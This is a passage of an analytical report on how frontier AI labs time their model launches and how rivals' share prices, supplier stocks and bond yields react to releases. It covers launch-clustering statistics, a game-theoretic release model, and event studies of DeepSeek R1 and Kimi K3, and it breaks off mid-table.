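Same-day launches are harder to attribute to chance. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026. The two companies launched on the same day on 5 February and again on 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

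If each lab had picked working days at random, the expected number of shared days would be 0.25, and the chance of two or more would be about 3 percent. If both labs launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, the chance would rise to 7 percent. Both percentages overstate the evidence for a connection, because someone noticed the pattern before choosing to test it.

### A gap of minutes

Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026), and the gap was reportedly 27 minutes. OODA Loop described OpenAI's announcement as timed for the same moment as Anthropic's. One company may well have launched in response to the other. But a lab that can launch at 27 minutes' notice already has a trained model, test results, a price, a finished announcement and enough servers to handle demand. Its research was already done,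 so the response could have changed only the hour of the launch.

The gaps between launches that stand out most clearly from chance are too short for a lab to have accelerated development, so a faster response is not a stronger one. Within minutes or days, a lab can change the timing of a launch and perhaps skip a final check. Within a few months, it can move staff and chips and finish a model sooner, but by then so many other launches have taken place that nobody can tell which one it was reacting to.

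The press often treats a short gap between launches as evidence that one lab was responding to another. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V4 a day later. *Six months of AI in 2026, and a whole lot of noise* describes DeepSeek as having fired back, but the larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), and DeepSeek can't have trained a model that large in a day.

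OpenAI may have worked faster in January because it had heard that Claude Opus 4.6 was coming, but the 27-minute gap between the two launches can't show whether it did.

### Shared calendars

Labs also launch together because they follow the same calendar. In September 2026 Sam Altman told CNBC that all the labs were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report, also quotes two people who doubted the timing was accidental.

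Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, said it was no coincidence that the labs had announced updates in the same week. Noah Faro of the start-up Farsight said the labs might know each other's plans because gossip travels quickly through the industry and because they rent computing power from the same few suppliers, so a shortage can reveal that a competitor is preparing something. Both men were inferring this from outside the labs.

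Altman's explanation fits part of the record. On 19 August, two weeks before the September launches, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused". But four labs had launched leading models within eight days that July, and Google and Meta both released smaller updates in August. Siegler offered another explanation for the lull, a White House plan to vet frontier models before release. Either a holiday or a regulatory delay would produce a quiet August and a busy September without any lab reacting to another.

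Regulation may also have synchronised the July launches. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* noted that the main question about any new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let people use it, and then GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same Thursday. If officials clear two models in the same week, the labs can launch together even if they finished the models months apart.

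SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta launched models on 8 and 9 July, soon after Claude Fable 5 became available again, but they may not have been reacting to its return. According to codingwithroby's *Five frontier models shipped*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access until after the controls ended on 30 June. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals chose the date of the model's return, which would normally make this a cleaner test of whether rivals react. But the same government was also deciding what other labs could release, so one change in its attitude could have freed all of these models at once.

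Other shared dates are more predictable. 新智元 reports that four Chinese labs launched flagship models in the week before the Spring Festival of 2026. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Flash at its annual developer conference in May. The February launches by Anthropic and OpenAI came three days before the Super Bowl, where both companies were due to run advertisements. Researchers can include dates like these in s(t) in advance because the events are scheduled independently of the launches.

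However, knowing the date in advance doesn't fully separate the effect of the calendar from that of competition. Labs may launch in the same week because customers are paying attention then, or because none of them wants to leave that attention to a rival. The calendar does explain why the launches fall in that week and not another. A lab that hurries to meet a conference deadline would be responding to the conference even if its rivals had announced nothing.

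### The release game

Competition need not produce clustering at all. The simple two-lab model in which Zhang and colleagues found the labs taking turns in the lead shows why. It works as follows:

1. A common research frontier advances by about one standard deviation of capability a year, and nothing the labs do can change that speed.
2. Each month, each lab either launches a model at the frontier for a fixed cost or keeps its current one, which falls another month behind.
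3. Both labs decide at the same moment, knowing how old both current models are.
4. Customers divide between the two labs and an open-weight alternative according to capability, and 60 percent of revenue is profit. One standard deviation of extra capability multiplies a model's market share relative to the alternative by about fifteen.
5. The labs value profit a year from now at 90 percent of profit today.

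Zhang and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither lab would gain by abandoning. The results depend on the cost of a launch:

| Cost of a launch (% of the market's annual revenue) | Launches per lab per year | Median time after rival's launch | Launches per lab per year if the two labs colluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 month | 4 |
| 0.6 or 0.8 | 4 | 2 months | 3 |
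| 1 to 3 | No equilibrium of this type | – | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5 months | 1.1 |

In every equilibrium the labs alternate and never launch in the same month, because a new model earns less when the rival's is also new. If both labs launch together, they split the customers who want the most capable model. A lab that waits for the rival's model to age can have most of those customers to itself for a while. Because each lab responds closely to the other, launches are spaced more evenly than they would be by chance. Testing only for short gaps would miss this response, or make it seem like evidence that the labs don't respond to each other.

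Anthropic's actual median gap since the last rival launch was one week, not the one or two months the model predicts. The number of labs explains some of the difference, because the last rival launch is more recent when more labs take turns. But 30 versions spread evenly over 116 weeks would still be 3.9 weeks apart. The model also predicts no same-day launches, yet some occurred.

Two of the timing model's assumptions probably account for much of the mismatch. The first is that time moves in monthly steps, so launches in different months are always at least one month apart. The second is that a lab can launch a frontier model whenever it likes. Real labs have a finished model only every few months, and they then have little reason to hold it for two months while a rival's model ages. The timing model also leaves out press attention, conferences, and the risk that customers choosing a supplier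 this week will sign a long contract.

The model also gives no single clear prediction for real launch costs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these costs are between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of annual revenue, a range that includes the costs at which no such equilibrium exists.

The last column of the table shows how rivalry accelerates launches. When a launch costs 0.4 percent of annual revenue, competing labs launch six times a year, while labs that agreed to maximise their joint profit would launch four times. Rivalry therefore makes launches 50 percent more frequent, even though the speed of research is fixed.

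### How often labs launch

Launches have become much more frequent. Keenable counts 21 releases by the ten labs in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, so the average interval fell from 17 days to just over four. Only 27 of the 223 releases it lists since 2018 took the lead on benchmarks. 新智元 gives an average of 73 days between major models from OpenAI and Anthropic combined in 2023, and 18 days in 2026.

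Averages like these depend on which models the count includes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures how often eight leading labs advance on Epoch AI's collection of tests. It excludes some sources because they also record minor variants of a model and resubmissions by outsiders, which arrive orders of magnitude faster than new flagships. It also drops tests that frontier models have already mastered, because further results on them provide no information about releases.

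By 新智元's count, Anthropic's average interval between launches fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second. The same article dates three successive Opus models to 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, which are 57 and 60 days apart. Anthropic was launching more often mainly because it had more product lines, such as Fable, and the gap between Opus models did not shrink.

Intervals can also shorten because launching becomes cheaper. Zhang and colleagues derive this from a model of a single lab whose unreleased capability grows at a steady rate, g. The lab waits until the improvement is large enough to justify the cost of evaluation, safety work and server capacity. If that threshold is Δ, then

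interval between launches = Δ ÷ g

Lower launch costs reduce Δ, so the lab launches more often and improves its product by less each time. Faster research raises g, which can shorten the interval too. An outsider can't tell which happened from the dates alone, but knowing how much each model improved helps. If the intervals and the improvements both halve, research is going no faster than before.

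Some observers attribute the change to research. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, argued that if AI had begun to help improve itself, even in a limited way, labs would launch more often, and that this appeared to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tested the claim by counting major releases since early 2023: 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, eight for Google, seven for Meta and five for DeepSeek. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up.

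By September, Google's and Meta's rapid updates had made that contrast less clear. AI doing more of the research inside labs is another possible cause of faster launches. According to Anthropic figures reported by 新智元, the share of the company's AI research work that Claude could lead independently rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. A lab that sped up for this reason would launch more often even if it had no rivals.

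The shorter intervals also make clustering harder to detect. At Keenable's 2023 rate, a randomly timed launch had a 33 percent chance of falling within a week after another release on the list, and at the 2025 rate the chance was 80 percent.

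## Share prices of rivals and suppliers

Rivals' share prices can move within minutes of a release, long before a rival could launch anything in reply. The change reflects how investors expect the release to affect rivals' profits. Researchers measure this change with an event study, which compares a share's return (its percentage change in price) around a dated event with the return it would normally have had over the same days.

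### How an event study works

MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the method. Applied to an AI release, the steps are:

1. Fix the event date, the first trading day on which investors could act on the news. If a lab releases a model on a holiday or after the stock exchange closes, this is the next trading day.
2. Choose an event window, usually at least the event date and the day after.
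3. Choose an estimation window, an earlier period that shows how the share normally behaves, such as the 120 trading days before the event window. The two windows shouldn't overlap, or the event will distort the estimate of normal behaviour.
4. Use the estimation window to fit a model of normal returns.
5. For each day of the event window, subtract the return that the model predicts from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
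6. Add up the daily figures to get the cumulative abnormal return.

The usual choice in step 4 is the market model:

R = a + b × Rm

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant a is the share's average return on days when the index doesn't move, and b is how many percentage points the share typically moves when the index moves by one.

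Take an invented rival whose shares have a = 0.05 percent and b = 1.3. A competitor releases a model on Tuesday.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.25% | −3.6% | −2.35% |
| Wednesday | +0.5% | +0.70% | −0.4% | −1.10% |
| Thursday | −0.4% | −0.47% | −0.9% | −0.43% |
| Total | | −1.02% | −4.9% | −3.88% |

The shares fell by 4.9 percent, but the market's movements explain about one point of that. The cumulative abnormal return is −3.9 percent.

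The change in a rival's share price at release measures the release's whole effect only if it came as a surprise. Suppose a release will cut the rival's value by 5 percent, and investors are already 80 percent sure it is coming. The shares will have fallen by 4 percent beforehand, and will fall by only about 1 percent more at the release. MacKinlay suggests also looking at returns before the event, but a longer window includes more unrelated news.

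### How large a reaction has to be

Abnormal returns are rarely zero, even when nothing important has happened. Suppose that this ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 2 percent a day, a plausible figure for a technology company. By convention, a result is statistically significant if noise alone would produce one as large less than 5 percent of the time. The threshold is

1.96 × 2% × √(days ÷ events)

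For one event and three days, this gives a threshold of 6.8 percent. The 3.9 percent fall in the example is well below that, and noise alone would produce a movement of at least 3.9 percent about one time in four. Averaging over 29 independent events lowers the threshold to about 1.3 percent.

If a release cut a rival's value by 6.8 percent, which is just at the threshold for significance, noise would push the measured figure below the threshold half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true effect must be about 9.7 percent for one event, or 1.8 percent for the average of 29. A company worth $2 trillion could therefore lose $100 billion, or 5 percent of its value, because of a rival's release, and an event study of that release would probably find no significant effect.

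AI releases also come too close together to be fully independent. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash a day later, so their three-day windows share two days. If the average correlation between 29 events were only 0.05, the threshold would rise from 1.3 to 2.0 percent. A single fall of 17 percent can also distort the average, moving it by 0.6 percentage points.

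### Competitive and industry-wide effects

A release can affect a rival's shares in two ways. The competitive effect moves the two firms' shares in opposite directions, because one gains the customers the other loses. The industry-wide effect moves all the firms' shares in the same direction, because the news reveals something about the whole industry. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to research on rivals' share prices, notes that the measured reaction is the net result of the two effects and is therefore usually small.

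When news about a company moves its share price, a rival's shares can move in the opposite direction or the same one. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give an example of each. In July 2020 Intel announced long delays to its next chip manufacturing technology. Its shares fell sharply, and those of its competitor AMD rose. In June 2021 US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen's shares rose, and Eli Lilly's rose too because investors thought Lilly's similar drug now had a better chance of approval.

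Either effect can dominate. According to EventStudyTools' summary of a 1992 study by Lang and Stulz, when a company goes bankrupt, its competitors' shares fall about 1 percent on average, because investors take the bankruptcy as bad news for the industry. In industries with few firms and little debt, competitors' shares instead rise about 2.2 percent, because those competitors can expect to take over the failed firm's customers. *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices* (Bordeman, Kannan and Pinheiro, 2018) found that when a company announces mass layoffs, its rivals' share prices move in the same direction as its own, most strongly in technology industries.

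A strong AI release can push another lab's share price in two directions. It threatens to take the lab's customers, but it may also convince investors that AI will be more useful than they thought, which raises the value of all companies that sell it. If the first effect is −4 percent and the second is +3 percent, the lab's shares fall by only 1 percent, and an event study will probably miss serious harm from competition. A supplier such as Nvidia doesn't compete with the labs for customers. Its share price depends on how many chips investors expect AI companies to buy.

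### Product launches before AI

Chen, Ho and Ik (2005), in *The Wealth Effect of New Product Introductions on Industry Rivals*, applied the market model to 863 product launches by 158 US-listed firms between 1987 and 1995. Over the two days ending on the day of the announcement, the announcing firms gained 0.38 percent on average and their rivals lost 0.12 percent. In 1987 dollars, the average announcer gained $49.3 million and its rivals together lost $29.7 million, or 60 percent as much.

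Rivals lost most in technology-based industries, and small or heavily indebted rivals also did worse. But rivals fared better when the product was very new, presumably because it enlarged the market. Chen and colleagues cite Kodak's entry into instant cameras, which expanded the market by 37 percent and helped Polaroid, the established firm. By this logic, the first chatbot might help other AI companies while the tenth upgrade to an existing model hurts them. Launches by firms that frequently announce products hurt rivals more, though Chen and colleagues had expected them to have less effect because they surprise investors less.

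This study would be hard to repeat for AI. With the noise assumed above, detecting an average effect of 0.12 percent over three days would take about 3,200 releases. Chen and colleagues needed fewer because they used a two-day window and averaged each industry's rivals into a portfolio, which is less noisy than a single share. They also excluded any launch by a firm that made another announcement within five days. Large technology companies make announcements so often that this rule would remove many of their AI releases.

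### Profits and research speed

A fall in a rival's expected profit is compatible with more research or with less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors value a lab's future income from customers at $300 billion and its future research costs at $200 billion, so the lab is worth $100 billion. A competitor then releases a better model, and the lab's value falls by 5 percent. Any of these expectations would explain it:

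| What investors expect the lab to do | Income | Research costs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend more to keep its customers | $300bn | $205bn | $95bn |
| Leave its research unchanged | $295bn | $200bn | $95bn |
| Cut research and accept a smaller market | $265bn | $170bn | $95bn |

The release might speed up the lab in the first case and slow it down in the third, yet the share price is the same in both. A rise in the share price would be just as ambiguous.

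Researchers can narrow the possibilities if they know how firms in the industry usually compete. Firms compete as strategic complements when the best reply to an aggressive rival is to become more aggressive, and as strategic substitutes when the best reply is to hold back. *An empirical analysis of strategic competition and firm values* (Sundaram, John and John, 1996) studied announcements of research and development (R&D) spending, and used data other than share prices to measure which kind of competition each firm faced. Extra spending raised the announcing firm's share price, but the price did less well where competition was closer to strategic complements. Sundaram and colleagues could therefore infer that investors cared how rivals would reply, but they did not learn the type of reply from the share prices.

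*How Does Strategic Competition Affect Firm Values?* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2002) applied the same measure to product launches. Theory expects rivals to hold back when competition is of the strategic substitutes kind. In those cases, when the announcing firm's shares rose, its rivals' shares generally fell by a small but significant amount. If AI labs compete in this way, a fall in a lab's shares after another lab's release would suggest that the lab whose shares fell will invest less. No one has an equivalent measure for frontier labs, most of which have had listed shares only briefly or not at all.

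### OpenAI and five large technology companies

In *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, Terada (2025) ran event studies on Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft around OpenAI's product launches, investments and partnerships. The release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the share price of any of the five. Microsoft's shares also did not react significantly when it invested in OpenAI, first $1 billion and later several billion more. Microsoft's shares gained when it built OpenAI's technology into Bing and Edge, and Apple's gained when it added the technology to the iPhone's operating system. Terada concludes that OpenAI strengthens these companies' existing products more than it competes with them.

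The partnership results support that conclusion for the partners, but the ChatGPT result is weak evidence that OpenAI was no threat. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, and investors took weeks to appreciate its importance, so a short window around the release could miss most of the reaction. The five companies are also conglomerates. If AI made up a tenth of a company's value, the AI business would have to lose 68 percent of its value to lower the company's share price by 6.8 percent. Microsoft's result is also harder to interpret because the company sold its own AI products and stood to profit from OpenAI's.

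Press reports that Alphabet declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT suggest that at least one of the five companies did respond. Terada (寺田) mentions these reports in a literature review, also written in Japanese, *OpenAIとGAFAMは、本当に競合しているのか?* (2025). If they are accurate, the release worried Alphabet's managers even though the event study found no significant change in the company's share price. The review found no earlier research on competition between OpenAI and the five, reached no clear result of its own, and called for other methods.

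### Averages over many releases

Studying more releases helps overcome noise, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers 29 frontier releases and 36 others. It ranks US-listed firms by how closely their shares moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. It then compares the top fifth of firms with the bottom fifth from the release date to five trading days later.

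The table shows how much better the top fifth did. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 or more meets the usual test of significance.

| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | t | 36 other releases | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.6 |
| Market model | 1.2% | 2.1 | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| Six common influences on share returns | 0.9% | 1.8 | 0.3% | 0.7 |

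Once the study adjusts for six influences, including the market, company size and recent price trends, the result for frontier releases is only marginally significant. It is about 0.7 points larger than the result for other releases, but that difference is roughly equal to its standard error, so the data don't clearly show that frontier releases matter more. The most exposed firms also outperformed by 0.34 percent a week in weeks without a frontier release, or about 0.4 points over six trading days, so part of the unadjusted 1.7 percent would have occurred anyway. The shares had begun to diverge before the releases, which suggests that investors expected some of them.

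The study is best read as evidence of an industry-wide effect. When a frontier lab releases a model, investors slightly favour firms that tend to do well when people use more AI. The study does not measure how releases affect rivals. The large company with the highest exposure is AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, and the chip maker AMD is among those with the most negative exposure. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, report something similar from Taiwan, where AI-related shares outperformed those of matched firms after OpenAI's announcements, and the gap was wider over longer windows. A lasting boom in AI shares would produce the same pattern, unless the matched firms benefited from it too.

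### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek put the cost of training the base model for R1 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. At the time, the training figure was a reason to think that AI companies might need far fewer chips, but analysts later questioned the figure.

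Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index at a price much closer to its competitors'. Running the index's tests cost 29 percent less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly four times as much as with Grok 4.5. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that investors took R1 as news about the cost of producing AI, and K3 as news that another company could supply it at the market price.

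Taboga compares share prices at the start and end of each reaction:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
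| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |

The S&P 500 fell equally after the releases of R1 and K3, but different companies' shares fell the most. The losses after R1 were concentrated among chip makers and other suppliers of computing power, while the largest losses after K3 were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese labs. K3 had replaced Zhipu's model as the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index.

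These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. As a rough adjustment, if Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, the market explains 3 percentage points of each fall, leaving −14.0 percent for R1 and −1.6 percent for K3. With daily noise of 2 percent, the threshold is 3.9 percent for the one trading day measured for R1 and 5.5 percent for the two days measured for K3. Nvidia's reaction to R1 is therefore clearly distinguishable from noise, but its reaction to K3 is not. Zhipu's fall would exceed the threshold even if its shares had daily noise of 5 percent, which would put the two-day threshold at about 14 percent. MiniMax's fall would be borderline at that noise level.

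DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, a US market holiday, so Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, counts Tuesday 21 January as day 0. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on day 4, the following Monday, after DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. A three-day window starting on the event date would have missed the fall. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* also dates R1 to 20 January, so only the longest of its windows includes the fall.

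Zhao's six-day window includes it too, but with daily noise of 2 percent, a six-day abnormal return has to exceed 9.6 percent to be significant. Taboga chose his windows from market commentary, after people knew when prices had moved, which makes false alarms more likely. Over five ordinary trading days, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one day's abnormal return looks significant. Nvidia's fall was far too large to be a false alarm of this kind, but Alphabet's 4.2 percent move could be one.

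Other news could also have affected share prices. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The market model removes only the average effect of such news, and a war affects some companies much more than others. Taboga points out that the effect of the releases could even have been larger than the falls, because other news could have pushed prices up as well as down.

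Comparing similar companies helps separate the effect of a release from news that affects them all. Alibaba's and Tencent's share prices barely moved after K3's release, so a general fear of war or a retreat from Chinese technology shares can't easily explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value, though news about Zhipu alone still could.

Alibaba and Tencent also develop large AI models, and Taboga attributes their small losses to their customers, distribution and computing infrastructure, which a better model from Moonshot doesn't take away. But their losses could also be small because AI models account for little of their value. If AI models made up a tenth of Alibaba's value and that part lost 35 percent, as Zhipu did, Alibaba's shares would fall by only 3.5 percent. Ordinary price movements could hide a fall of that size, so the data can't show whether Alibaba's AI business was protected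 or was just a small part of the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic are unlisted, so Taboga uses futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, whose prices depend on what the companies will be worth when they go public. He warns that few people trade these futures, so a handful of orders can move the price. The larger fall for OpenAI (5.0 percent, against 1.8 percent for Anthropic) is therefore poor evidence that K3 hurt OpenAI more.

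Zhipu is the clearest case of a competitive effect in these data, but its share price doesn't show whether K3 made it work faster. Its managers may have pushed harder to regain their position. The fall could also have slowed Zhipu down, because a company whose share price has fallen 35 percent must sell 54 percent more shares to raise the same amount for chips and staff.

### Choosing what to compare a share with

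Researchers often add an industry index to the market model, so that news about chips in general doesn't count as news about Nvidia. But if the release moves the whole industry, this adjustment also removes part of the release's effect on Nvidia. The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia, assuming for simplicity that its shares normally move one for one with each index.

| Nvidia compared with | R1 | K3 |
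|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −15.5% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −7.9% | +1.2% |

Measured against the semiconductor index, Nvidia's loss after R1 is halved, and its loss after K3 becomes a gain. But the index includes Nvidia, and most of the other members fell after R1 for the same reason. The S&P 500 isn't a neutral benchmark either. If Nvidia made up 6 percent of it in January 2025, Nvidia's fall alone accounted for 1.0 of the 1.5 percentage points the index lost.

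An index that includes rivals can also exaggerate a company's abnormal loss. Johannesson and colleagues explain that AMD gained when Intel announced its delays, so an index that included AMD would have been higher that day, and the model would have predicted too high a return for Intel. They suggest leaving affected competitors out of the index, using only a broad market index, or looking at price movements within the day. Looking within the day works when news arrives at a known minute, as an earnings report does, but not for a release like R1, whose importance took investors a week to recognize.

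Researchers can leave out the affected firms only if they know which ones they are, and AI releases can affect companies well outside the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work such as reviewing contracts, and shares in the information companies Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. None of them is a frontier lab, so even a large fall in their share prices is not direct evidence of whether other labs will develop AI faster.

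### Who gained from DeepSeek

If R1 made AI cheaper, companies that use AI should have gained while those that sell it lost. Zhao tested this on US-listed firms, using transcripts of their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls to identify those that had discussed generative AI. The 733 firms that had done so gained 1.2 percent relative to the rest between 21 and 28 January, or about $200 billion in total. AI providers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao analysed separately, lost 4.6 percent. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), an event study of US semiconductor shares, also found a significant negative reaction to R1.

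Donald Trump became president on the day DeepSeek released R1, and investors were worried about tariffs that month. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with firms that had discussed tariffs in place of those that had discussed AI. He then ran it on the six trading days before the release. Neither test found an effect. The gains didn't reverse over the following month, and they were larger for firms that had trouble raising money, which had the most to gain from a cheaper model.

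The result is consistent with investors expecting profits to shift from AI companies to their customers. It is less informative about DeepSeek's rivals, because the 4.6 percent figure combines model developers with the firms that sell them chips. A developer might lose customers to R1 while saving money on chips, whereas a chip maker faces only the loss of demand.

### What rivals did next

Taboga also looked at what other companies launched after the two releases. Days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it to top the Artificial Analysis index. Google introduced several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators speculated that US labs keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga considers the timing of the launches consistent with this but notes that no public evidence confirms it.

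Opus 5 kept to the roughly two-month interval between Opus models, so a reaction to K3 looks less likely. If Anthropic brought the release forward because of K3, it probably did so by only a few days, and it must have trained the model before K3 came out.

The launches that Taboga links to R1 took longer. OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, more than six months after R1, and Nvidia presented its Nemotron 3 family in December. Both companies had enough time to develop new models in response. But these were mostly small or specialised models, so even if R1 prompted them, they aren't evidence that the frontier moved faster. Taboga also mentions Google's open-weight Gemma models, a series Google started before R1.

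After R1's release, investors mainly feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion in the period ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes the increase to people using much more AI as it became cheaper. Nvidia might have sold even more chips without R1, but the 17 percent fall in its share price poorly predicted how much computing power the labs would buy.

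## Bond yields and forecasts as signs of news about the pace of AI

Economists use government bonds, which aren't tied to any one AI company, to test whether a release changes investors' beliefs about how fast AI as a whole is advancing. A change in those beliefs wouldn't show that rivals had responded, because a release could convince investors that AI is advancing faster than they had expected even if every rival carried on as before.

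### Why a release might move yields

When a bond's price rises, its yield falls. Economists measure changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that investors who expect very powerful AI soon should push bond yields up, whether they are hopeful or afraid. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who think AI may kill everyone. If they save less, they buy fewer bonds, and yields rise. Uncertainty pushes yields down, because people who can't tell whether AI will make them richer or poorer tend to save more.

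A simplified version of the standard model is

real yield ≈ impatience + γ × growth + risk − uncertainty

Growth here is the expected annual growth in consumption. Risk is the annual probability of an event after which bonds no longer matter, either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and economists often set it at 2. With γ at 2, a release that raised expected growth by 0.1 percentage points a year would raise the real yield by 20 basis points. The same increase in risk would raise it by 10 basis points.

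Chow and colleagues applied this reasoning to the level of interest rates. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that investors either did not expect such AI within that time or were badly mistaken. But the level of rates also depends on many other things, such as government borrowing, so Andrews and Farboodi study how yields change around releases.

### Thirty release dates

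The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 release dates from four labs between November 2022 and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi track ordinary US Treasury bonds and TIPS, which are Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Their main windows run from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, so many of them overlap. OpenAI, xAI and Google released models on 12, 17 and 18 November 2025. The following day, 19 November, was therefore the fifth trading day after one release, the second after another and the first after the third. The regression treats the change in yields that day as

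change = effect on day 5 + effect on day 2 + effect on day 1 + effects of other releases nearby + noise

It uses all the releases together to estimate the effect for each day of the window, then adds up the daily effects to get the total change. This assumes that every release has the same effect on the same day of its window. Andrews and Farboodi accept that releases may differ, in which case the estimates mix the effects of different releases at different times. They think this is better than ignoring the overlap between windows.

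### Sorting releases into good and bad news

Because some releases disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, to separate good news about the pace of AI from bad. In one question, forecasters predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding test of human-like conversation, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. In 2026 the median forecast from about 1,900 people was November 2030.

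A release counts as "faster" if the median moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and as "slower" if the median moved later. There are 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones. Yields fell mainly around the faster releases. The changes around the slower ones were smaller and statistically insignificant.

The sorting has the same overlap problem as the yields. The windows for the OpenAI and Google releases of November 2025 share 27 of their 31 trading days, so largely the same movement in the forecast determines how both releases are classified.

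Finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. A more direct check is to rank all the releases by how far the forecast moved, rank them again by how far yields moved, and compare the two orders. For ten-year Treasuries over the 15-day window, the correlation was 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical orders. If forecasts and yields were unrelated, the results across all maturities would be this strong only 0.3 percent of the time. Over the 30-day window, the correlation fell to 0.15 and was not significant.

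Yields did not rise around the slower releases, even though bad news should raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast later passed 95 percent and had little room to rise.

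### Two tests for chance

The permutation test, which compares the real release dates with random ones, assumes that the timing of releases within a calendar year is effectively random. But launches cluster, which gives reason to doubt this. If three labs launch in a week when yields happen to fall, that week counts three times. Random dates cluster less often, so the test may overstate the certainty of the result.

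The time-shift test avoids that assumption by leaving the release dates alone:

1. Move the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by one trading day and run the regression again.
2. Repeat this for every shift of up to 199 trading days in each direction.
3. Count how many shifted series produce a result at least as extreme as the real one.

Neighbouring shifts give nearly the same result, so the 398 shifts are not independent trials. Andrews and Farboodi therefore divide the count by about half of 398, which makes the test harder to pass.

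The time-shift test assumes instead that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. That is doubtful, because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly and later cut them. The test also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. The probabilities are adjusted because testing many maturities makes a false positive more likely.

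| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
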